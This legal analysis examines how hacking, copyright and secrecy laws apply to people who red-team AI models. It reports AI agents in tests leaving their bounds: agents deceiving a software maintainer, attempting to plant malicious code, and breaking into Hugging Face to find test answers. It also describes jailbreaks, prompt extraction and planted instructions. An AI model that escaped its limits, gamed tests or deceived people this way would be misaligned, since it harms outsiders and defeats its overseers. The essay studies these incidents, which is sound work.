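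AISI's staff are civil servants, but section 58 of the Terrorism Act does not expressly exempt them, though official testing would be a very strong reasonable excuse. They would still need clearance to see British secrets, and they could not receive American nuclear secrets merely because CAISI had them. The two countries share some nuclear weapons information under a 1958 defence agreement, but officials would have to arrange for it to cover AISI.

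Government testing is a good way to avoid the legal problem when the right agency runs the tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can test models for nuclear weapons knowledge because it already has cleared experts and secure computers. Sending a transcript of such a test to an agency that lacks them could itself be an offence. These arrangements do not help independent researchers unless the government hires them or gives them the necessary clearance.

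### What the June 2026 executive order changes

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

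The order also calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. This access may therefore begin well before public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licensing or approval system.

None of this creates a safe harbour for weapons tests. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear tests or protect anyone from prosecution, and it states that it creates no enforceable rights. A president also cannot override criminal statutes by executive order. A company that gives the government early access to its model still has the same legal duties when its staff handle Restricted Data or a select agent.

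Even if the president extended the scheme to weapons tests, it would suit some of them badly. Officials could ask a model written questions within 30 days, but the Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, not counting recruitment and analysis. Developers might also learn little from the results, because the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate", as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes. The blog adds that developers have limited means of challenging a decision to designate their model.

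Two days after the order, two House members released a draft bill that would stop states from requiring any tests before a model's release, according to Insurance Journal. If enacted, it would prevent states from filling the gap by requiring pre-release biological or nuclear tests themselves.

The order could even increase the legal risk for people who test AI models for hacking ability. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally, and it makes no exception for research.

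## Forbidden acts: testing whether AI agents can break into computers

Hacking is a crime because the computer's owner has not agreed to it, so a network test is lawful as long as the agent attacks only machines whose owners have given permission. In July 2026, OpenAI and AISI each discovered that agents in their tests had acted against outsiders. No court has decided who is responsible when that happens.

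### Access without authorisation

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information. The offence covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, as a federal appeals court explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

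The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department allowed searches only for police work, but his valid password gave him access to the database. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

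The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren did not commit a federal hacking offence because the gate was open to him, even though he had a bad reason for going through it. By the same logic, a good reason alone does not give a tester a defence for going through a closed gate. The court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to close a gate or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

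In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The offence applies even if the attempt fails, and carries up to two years in prison. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by people who intend to impair a computer or are reckless about impairing it, and carries up to ten years.

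Section 3A forbids people to make, adapt, supply or obtain a program that they intend someone to use for hacking. It also forbids them to supply a program that they believe someone is likely to use to commit a hacking offence. A tester who builds attack software for her own range is safe, because attacking her own range is not an offence. She takes a greater risk if she publishes software that turns an ordinary model into a capable hacking agent, since she may well expect some of the people who download it to misuse it. The CFAA has no general offence covering hacking tools, although it does ban trafficking in passwords.

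### Whose permission a tester needs

The table shows how the law treats a network test in four settings.

| What the agent can attack | Whose permission the tester needs | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Her own isolated range | Her own, and sometimes her cloud provider's | Lawful |
| Her own range, with internet access | The same, plus that of anyone whose system the agent enters | Lawful while the agent stays in the range; unsettled if it leaves |
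| A consenting company's live system | The company's, plus that of the owners of connected systems | Lawful within the agreed limits |
| The system of someone who knows nothing about the test | That person's, which she does not have | A crime if she directs the attack |

The model's developer does not appear in the table unless it also owns the target. It can allow the tester to switch off the model's filters and ask for attacks, but it cannot authorise access to other people's computers. If a developer told a tester to attack whatever the agent could find online, the tester would commit an offence by obeying, and the developer might be guilty of helping.

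A company that consents to testing on its live system may not control everything connected to it. A shop's website may rely on a payment firm, a cloud host and its customers' own accounts. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, therefore agree a written scope that lists what they may attack.

A scope can still fail to protect testers if the person who signs it lacks the authority to approve the test. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but county officials said the state could not authorise anyone to break into a county building. The pair faced burglary charges, which prosecutors eventually dropped. The same dispute over authority could arise with a shared computer system.

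AI agents make the problem worse because they choose for themselves how to carry out an attack. A human tester who reaches another company's server can stop and call someone, but an agent may carry on. Its scope therefore has to be enforced by technical barriers as well as set out in a document.

If the target's owner knows nothing about the test, a tester who directs the attack has no permission to rely on. Her motive may persuade a US prosecutor to drop the case under the Justice Department's charging policy, and British campaigners have proposed a defence for such work. But neither the policy nor the proposed defence gives her authorisation.

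### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI had given its agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The people affected included the maintainer of the public software project that an agent tried to corrupt, and others who received deceptive messages from the agent. AISI told GitHub, the project's host, before publishing its account of the test. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. No prosecution or lawsuit over the test was publicly known by early December.

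Some of the conduct may not legally have been hacking. Anyone can open an account on a public website and suggest a change to a project, so an agent that does this under a false name has lied but has not clearly entered a closed part of a computer. The malicious code is more serious because, if the maintainer had approved it, it could have run on other people's machines without their consent. Attempting this is a crime if a person intended it, but nobody at AISI did. The Computer Misuse Act has no general exemption for civil servants who test models, so AISI's staff would have to rely on that lack of intent.

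A claim that AISI was careless would have more evidence to support it. AISI had not told the agents to avoid the open internet or to leave real people alone. It admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI also had warnings four days before the first of the 19 actions. On 21 July, it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

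In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In its own October assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The replay matters more for liability, because a tester who now relies on written instructions alone to protect outsiders will find it hard to claim that she could not have known the instructions might fail.

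### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with reduced safeguards. It had meant to keep its agents off the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI also disclosed in July that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. It said its own customers' data was not affected.

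Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before anyone knew who was responsible. Hugging Face went public on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued that the episode showed a need for better rules on sharing such information.

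Two lawsuits have followed, neither of them from Hugging Face. LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

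California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations in either case, and no criminal charges were public by early December.

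Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* describes a lawsuit as unlikely because the two companies praised each other throughout the fortnight after the hack. If Hugging Face doesn't sue, a court may never rule on the simplest version of the question.

Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models and to report certain incidents. Companies that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). As that account describes it, the bill would not protect a careful tester from liability if their agent escaped anyway.

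### Whose act is it?

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a court has to decide which person or company, if any, carried out the break-in. The closest American authority is the Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August 2026 about Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to do so.

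The appeals court lifted that order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Smith wrote that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity had sent the assistant instructions, but its servers never accessed Amazon's. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In September it refused to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

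This reasoning works against testers. In a network test, the tester is the user, because she sets the task and starts the agent. AISI did this with models that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied. In its own tests, OpenAI both supplied the model and ran the agent, so it could not pass responsibility to a customer.

However, the Ninth Circuit limited its decision to Comet's use of Amazon and left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to enter a system through it. Because Comet's users wanted it to shop on Amazon, the court also did not have to consider an agent that does something its user never requested. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Although the man was the agent's user, he did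 not necessarily intend a break-in.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A person who tells an agent to hack a stranger is as guilty as one who uses ordinary hacking software. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) contrasts this with two harder cases. If a user gives a capable agent a vague goal and it breaks in along the way, the law firm thinks a court might consider whether the break-in was foreseeable. If the agent does something that nobody could reasonably have expected, the firm thinks a court would struggle to find criminal intent.

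Foreseeability alone should not be enough for the main offence, because the CFAA requires the defendant to access the computer intentionally. A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, which allows a court to treat people as knowing something if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. A company that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning where its agents went might fit that description, but one whose monitoring was merely poor would not.

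Commentators often compare these incidents to the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet. He had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite the case in support of liability for AI companies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there, whereas OpenAI had tried to stop its agents from leaving at all.

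Cohen and colleagues also point to a CFAA offence for anyone who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company may be reckless if it removes a powerful model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. But the offence also requires the defendant to have entered the computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Section 3 of the British Act similarly requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, sees a possible gap in UK law, under which it may not be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

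Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that most observers therefore expect no hacking charges over the July incidents. It explains that a charge requires intentional access and that no human decided to break in, and adds that the incidents did little real damage. It also quotes a more cynical prediction that prosecutors might be keener to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

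Negligence fits better, though only for civil claims. A claimant would have to show that the tester owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law compensates. OpenAI's own account contains useful evidence on precautions. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Cheating is easier to foresee when an agent's task may be impossible. One of OpenAI's teams had also noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, although the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant.

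Even so, a negligence claim could fail because American and British courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as one. A claimant cannot easily sue under the CFAA instead, because it allows civil suits only over violations of the statute and excludes claims for negligently designed software.

A tester's knowledge can change during a test. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, because a model's written reasoning is not human knowledge. But if an employee had read it and let the test continue, a prosecutor could have argued that the company intended whatever the agent did next. Live monitoring therefore protects outsiders only if someone acts on what it finds, and a company that monitors but does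 nothing is in a worse legal position.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment and who approved it before they reduce any safeguards. Such a record would help a company that took sensible precautions, but it would be the claimant's best evidence against a company that identified the danger and went ahead without them.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. That looks like an ordinary mistake, which could be negligent but is very unlikely to be criminal. AISI, by contrast, had chosen to allow internet access, and OpenAI had relied on a barrier that failed. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, warned that treating the events at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI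 alike would lead companies to fix the wrong problem.

A person who directs a break-in is liable for it whatever tool she uses, and an AI agent's autonomy is not in itself an excuse. Alston & Bird notes that under a California statute, a defendant in a civil case generally cannot escape liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously, although the claimant must still prove the rest of her case. But no court has decided whether someone who starts a risky test "intentionally" accesses a computer she never had in mind, what precautions a tester owes to strangers, or how to divide responsibility between an evaluator and the developer whose model it tests.

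### Can a prompt be a break-in?

Red-teamers also attack the model itself, with prompts that get round its filters. Researchers who use such prompts could be committing a hacking offence if this counts as unauthorised access.

Lawyers were asking similar questions about AI systems before chatbots became popular. Researchers had tricked Cylance, an antivirus program, into treating ransomware as harmless. Two other researchers had copied the model behind Proofpoint's email filter, practised on the copy and then got messages past the real filter. Neither attack required a stolen password. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) raised the question for language models.

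Under *Van Buren*, whether a prompt counts as unauthorised access should depend on whether it lets the tester into a part of the computer that is closed to her. A tester with an ordinary account has permission to send prompts and read the replies. If she gets the model to write something its filters should have blocked, she still has not entered a closed part of the computer. A company could argue that the filter is itself a gate, but this argument seems weak because a filter controls the model's answers, not the user's access to files or databases. The argument becomes stronger if courts decide that written rules can close a gate, since most companies' terms of service forbid such prompts.

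A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's records or run commands on the company's servers is much more like hacking, because the tester has used it to reach something off limits to her. She should test for such flaws only with the company's permission, or use dummy accounts on a system of her own.

Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions is a borderline case under the CFAA. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts, alleging under the CFAA and other claims that Pathway had used prompts to extract those instructions. Pathway could argue that the chatbot had simply answered its questions, while OpenEvidence could argue that the instructions were private data. No appeals court has settled the question yet.

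British law may be stricter than American law. In 1999 the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts but had looked up others and passed on the details. The judges held that permission to see one set of data did not authorise access to similar data. A British court might therefore ask whether an AI company had consented to the particular way a tester used its model. A tester who knew that the terms forbade that use could face more legal risk in Britain than in America.

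The tester takes a different risk if she plants instructions on a web page to see whether other people's agents follow them. She may cause a stranger's computer to act without its owner's consent, and the company that made the agent cannot consent on the owner's behalf. She can avoid this problem by setting up both the page and the agent herself. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, hacking law does not restrict what she types into it.

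## Exemptions for security research and how they have failed

Security researchers look for flaws in other people's software so that the flaws can be fixed. Over about 25 years, American officials have come to tolerate this work through a temporary exemption from copyright law and a federal promise not to prosecute. Neither prevents a state prosecutor from bringing charges. When AI researchers asked for a similar copyright exemption in 2024, officials refused, mainly because they thought the researchers did not need one.

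### A copyright law that caught researchers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans circumventing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was worried about pirated films and music, but software is copyrighted too. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a car's computer to look for flaws can therefore violate section 1201 without pirating anything. The copyright owner can claim up to $2,500 for each act. Someone who breaks locks wilfully and for financial gain faces up to five years in prison for a first offence. The section also separately bans making and distributing tools for breaking the locks.

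Congress included exceptions for research, but they are narrow. The exception for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. The one for encryption research requires the researcher to have tried to get permission, and a court may consider her training and whether she told the copyright owner what she found. Neither exception applies if she breaks another law in doing the research.

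In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat its new methods of marking digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded. When they prepared to present their results in 2001, the group warned them that they could face legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. They presented it a few months later, after they sued and the industry backed down.

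Four years later, Felten's student J. Alex Halderman found security flaws in copy-protection software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on customers' computers. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, and customers remained exposed during that time.

### An exemption that expires every three years

Congress also provided a way to add exceptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt types of work if petitioners show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of them. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Each exemption lasts only until the next round.

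The exemption for security research grew slowly. In 2006 it covered little more than CDs like Sony's. In 2015 the Librarian extended it to consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices, but delayed most of the extension for a year. In 2018 the Librarian removed the limits on the type of device. A researcher must still have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator.

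Until 2021, a researcher also lost the exemption if her work violated any other law. Halderman and others asked for broader protection that year, and GitHub supported them in *FUD chills* (2021), arguing that unclear rules discouraged research and left everyone less safe. The Librarian dropped the condition about other laws, but added a warning that the exemption is not a defence against liability under those laws. It does not excuse a breach of contract either, as the law-firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains. The Librarian also cannot lift the bans on distributing tools, so a researcher may be allowed to break a digital lock but not to share the program she used.

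Supporters have to petition again each time the security research exemption comes up for renewal. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed the August 2026 deadline as "renew or lose". Renewal looks safe this time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption, and in October the Register announced that she intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, the only one to attract meaningful opposition. But the new rule has not yet been adopted, and any project that runs past October 2027 depends on it.

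### The Justice Department's definition of good faith

The section 1201 copyright exemption does not affect the CFAA, the main US hacking law. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research almost word for word from that exemption.

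Under that definition, the researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. She must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use what she learns primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. The department says it would be bad faith, for example, to look for flaws in order to extort money from the owner. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before they bring any CFAA charge.

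This definition suits someone who finds a hole in a bank's website and tells the bank, but it suits AI testers less well. A tester who shows that a chatbot discriminates, or that it explains how to make a poison, has not clearly found a "security flaw". A tester who measures how well an agent can attack computer networks has a different problem, because she is not trying to fix the computers it attacks. If she used the agent to attack a stranger's server, she could hardly say that she had accessed the server solely to correct its flaws.

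In 2024 the department was considering how to protect people from CFAA charges when they disclose flaws in AI systems, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

### What AI researchers asked for in 2024

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) covers Jonathan Weiss's petition for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, and two policy groups, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, wanted the exemption to include other harmful outputs. The council argued that the existing exemption for security research might not protect someone who manipulated a model into producing synthetic child abuse material, because this may not count as security research. A group of academics, including Longpre, joined the request.

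The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The Register must consult the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), which supported an exemption.

The opponents were an app industry association, a group of copyright owners and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They complained that the proposal could cover "any computer under the sun", including disc players with AI features. They also argued that its supporters had not identified a digital lock that anyone needed to break, and that the researchers' real problem was the AI companies' terms of service.

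The Register accepted much of that last argument and recommended refusal. She called the research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that the obstacles came from companies' control of their online services, which an exemption would not change. She quoted the researchers' own statement, in their paper, that legal protection would not stop companies from suspending accounts.

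She also concluded that the usual methods of testing a chatbot probably do not violate section 1201. The table gives her reasoning for each method.

| What the tester does | Why it probably does not break a lock |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | She logs in with valid details, which most trial courts have held is not circumvention |
| Slows her requests to stay under a usage limit | She is complying with the limit |
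| Spreads requests over several internet addresses | The limit does not effectively control access, though the evidence on this was thin |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt, worded to get past the model's safeguards | The system processes it like any other prompt |
| Fine-tunes away a model's safety training | Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken that training, so it is unlikely to count as a lock |

On jailbreaks, the Register reasoned that a lock in the legal sense requires a key, such as a password, and that a chatbot's safeguards don't require one because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer. She added that section 1201 does not cover opening new accounts, but that she was not approving of the practice.

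NTIA agreed with most of this, but it thought that a tester who uses a jailbreak to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions does circumvent a lock, because the developer trained the model to keep them secret. The Register's view is advice, so a court could prefer NTIA's. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that NTIA tends to consider policy, whereas the Office considers what section 1201 authorizes it to do.

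### Did the refusal hurt anyone?

The Register wanted proof that fear of section 1201 had stopped someone's research, and she found none. Researchers in one study left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiments partly because its maker, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. They did not mention section 1201. In another case, the image company Midjourney banned a researcher, who opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those too, but there was no sign it had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

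Tim Boucher, who tests AI systems professionally, wrote in a statement for the Hacking Policy Council's submission that he had found a major image generator would produce nude pictures of people without their consent if he asked for a "beach party". The company had no private channel for reporting the flaw, so he published it. After a journalist reproduced the results, the company suspended his account. Boucher said he could not check whether the flaw had been fixed, because opening a second account might violate the DMCA.

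Boucher's statement is good evidence that uncertainty about the law deters people. But the Register thought that what he was afraid to do was probably legal, so a clear official statement would have helped him almost as much as an exemption. The Register also worried that an exemption might imply that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

Her answer leaves some testers at legal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that section 1201 probably still forbids them to break encryption for good-faith AI research that has a purpose other than security. This could affect someone who wants to examine a biased model locked inside a household device. The exemption would not have legalised the image test either, because it would have lifted only a copyright ban.

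The Register invited AI researchers to return with better evidence, and the next chance is the round that ends in 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes but names only one, on repair, so it is unclear whether any covers AI. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Any new exemption would take effect around October 2027.

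### Arrested with a contract in hand

Even researchers with written permission have gone to jail. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, penetration testers from the security firm Coalfire, set off the alarm in an Iowa courthouse. They waited for the police and showed them a letter from the state's court administration. Officials named in the letter confirmed the job by telephone, but the county sheriff disputed the state's authority over the building and had the two men arrested.

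The testers spent about 20 hours in jail before posting bail of $50,000 each. The court administration then said it had not expected them to force their way into a building. Prosecutors reduced the burglary charges to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026, days before the trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

A tester whose permission is vague or comes from the wrong body may therefore be protected only after years of litigation. The Justice Department's policy would not have helped even if it had existed in 2019, because it covers federal hacking charges and the testers faced state charges for entering a building. The dispute over forced entry also suggests that a company hiring an AI tester should specify which methods the agent may use.

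### A governor who called a reporter a hacker

In October 2021, Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri education website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers. The numbers were in a page's source code, which a visitor's browser downloads automatically. The newspaper told the state and waited for officials to remove the page before publishing the story.

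The education department drafted a statement thanking the newspaper. Governor Mike Parson instead called Renaud a hacker, asked a county prosecutor to consider charges and had the state highway patrol investigate. In February 2022 the prosecutor declined to bring charges, but said there was an argument that someone had broken the law.

Renaud did what advocates of responsible disclosure recommend and still spent four months under threat of prosecution. Missouri had no rule by which he could know in advance that he was safe. The threat of prosecution is greatest when a researcher embarrasses the people who can ask for an investigation, as an AI tester might by showing that a government chatbot was leaking personal data.

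A prosecutor's charging policy does not protect researchers from civil lawsuits, which public bodies can also bring. In 2024 a ransomware gang stole data from the city of Columbus, Ohio, and the city played down the theft. A researcher, David Leroy Ross, showed journalists that the stolen files contained readable personal information. The city sued him and obtained a temporary court order barring him from sharing the files. The two sides later settled.

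### A conviction in Germany

In 2021 a freelance programmer in Germany was looking into a client's technical problem when he found a plain-text password in software from a company called Modern Solution. The password gave access to a database with details of about 700,000 online shoppers. The flaw became public after he contacted the company. Modern Solution reported him to the police, who searched his home and took his computers.

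A court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November. The judges held that even a badly hidden password counts as protection, and German law had no exception for people who bypass such protection in good faith. The justice ministry published a draft exception the same month, but the governing coalition collapsed within days.

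The German case is a better argument for a statute than the American ones, because the German courts applied the offence as written and only the legislature could have changed the result. In Iowa and Missouri, prosecutors eventually dropped the cases.

### Belgium and Portugal write the protection into law

Belgium and Portugal have passed laws under which a researcher does not need the owner's consent, provided she meets certain conditions.

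| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| When adopted | In force in 2023, revised in 2024 | December 2025 |
| Motive | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find flaws and improve security, with no profit beyond normal pay |
| Reporting | A short notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and a full one within 72 | Immediate notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity agency |
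| Methods | Only what is necessary and proportionate | The same, with an express ban on phishing, malware, stealing passwords and overloading systems |
| Afterwards | No publication without the agency's agreement | Delete any data within ten days of the repair |

Both laws are clearer than the American policy, because a researcher can more easily prove that she sent a report within 24 hours than that she acted in good faith. Portugal also lists the forbidden methods, so she knows in advance what to avoid. A serious drawback of the Belgian law is that she needs the agency's agreement before she can publicly criticise a slow company. Neither law protects her from prosecution in another country if the computer she tests is there.

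The Portuguese and Belgian exemptions would also do little for a network test that goes wrong. Both protect people who search for flaws in order to report them, whereas the tester wants to know what her agent can do. In AISI's July 2026 test, an agent invented identities to deceive a software maintainer, which would probably have broken Portugal's ban on deceptive methods. A tester who did not notice her agent's intrusion for several days would miss Belgium's deadline if it ran from the moment the agent found the flaw.

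More countries may follow. Latvia's defence ministry was consulting until late August 2026 on a safe harbour for researchers, according to *Policy Pulse*.

### The United Kingdom is still considering a defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for good-faith research. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal, worried that the website was fake, and typed a few characters into its address to test it. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400, because Cuthbert knew he did not have permission.

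The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of security companies and others, has been asking for a statutory defence since 2020. It wants courts to weigh the likely harm and benefit of the research, whether the researcher acted proportionately, what she intended and how competent she was. This test would be flexible, but researchers would have trouble predicting the outcome. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and share flaws, subject to safeguards, but it is still a proposal.

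Like the technology testing defence, it would not prevent an arrest or a charge, so a researcher would be better off with an exemption like Belgium's.

### Does legal protection lead to more reports?

Researchers say that the law deters them. In a 2016 survey by a group NTIA convened, 60 per cent of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. In a 2020 survey for the CyberUp Campaign, about four in five British security professionals said they had worried about breaking the law. Both surveys measured people's fears rather than their behaviour, and CyberUp was campaigning for a change in the law.

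There is some evidence that people report more security flaws when they have permission to look for them. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited vetted hackers to attack some of its public websites for about a month. More than 1,400 registered, and they found 138 genuine flaws that nobody else had reported. But the department also paid them and gave them somewhere to send reports, and either could explain much of the response.

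Protection therefore probably increases reporting, but the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small if researchers have nobody to report to. Boucher's problem began when the company had no private channel, and a legal exemption would not have created one.

### The danger of protecting careless or malicious hackers

Criminals sometimes describe themselves as researchers. In 2016 two hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Both hackers later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up the theft.

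Paige Thompson, who took more than 100 million people's data from the bank Capital One, claimed at trial that she was a well-meaning hacker. The jury convicted her in June 2022, a month after the Justice Department announced its policy. She had also used computers she broke into to mine cryptocurrency for herself, which is hard to reconcile with research.

These cases show that the label is easy to abuse, but investigators can often detect the abuse because thieves keep the data, demand payment or tell nobody. Copyright owners seem to have accepted the section 1201 exemption, since none of them meaningfully opposed its renewal in 2026. Their acceptance is only weak evidence that the exemption is harmless, because the people most at risk from a careless hacker are the users of the system she tests, not copyright owners.

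The more serious objection to exempting AI testing is that it could excuse carelessness. Belgium requires researchers to do no more than necessary, which presupposes that they can stop at the first record in a database, but an AI agent may copy every record before anyone looks at its logs. If testers were excused for this because they meant well, the database's owner would bear the harm from a test she had never agreed to.

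In 2024, the Register of Copyrights had "significant reservations" about letting researchers use other companies' servers without permission, partly because large numbers of AI queries are expensive to run. An AI company can limit that cost by closing the researcher's account, but the owner of a computer that an agent has broken into may not know that a test is under way.

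## Promises by AI companies not to sue or ban testers

An AI company can stop a researcher from testing its models even if she has committed no crime, because its terms of service usually let it close her account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Some companies now promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a few proposals would also stop companies from banning these testers.

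By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Suspended researchers could lose hundreds of dollars in fees and had trouble opening new accounts because companies blocked their credit cards and email addresses.

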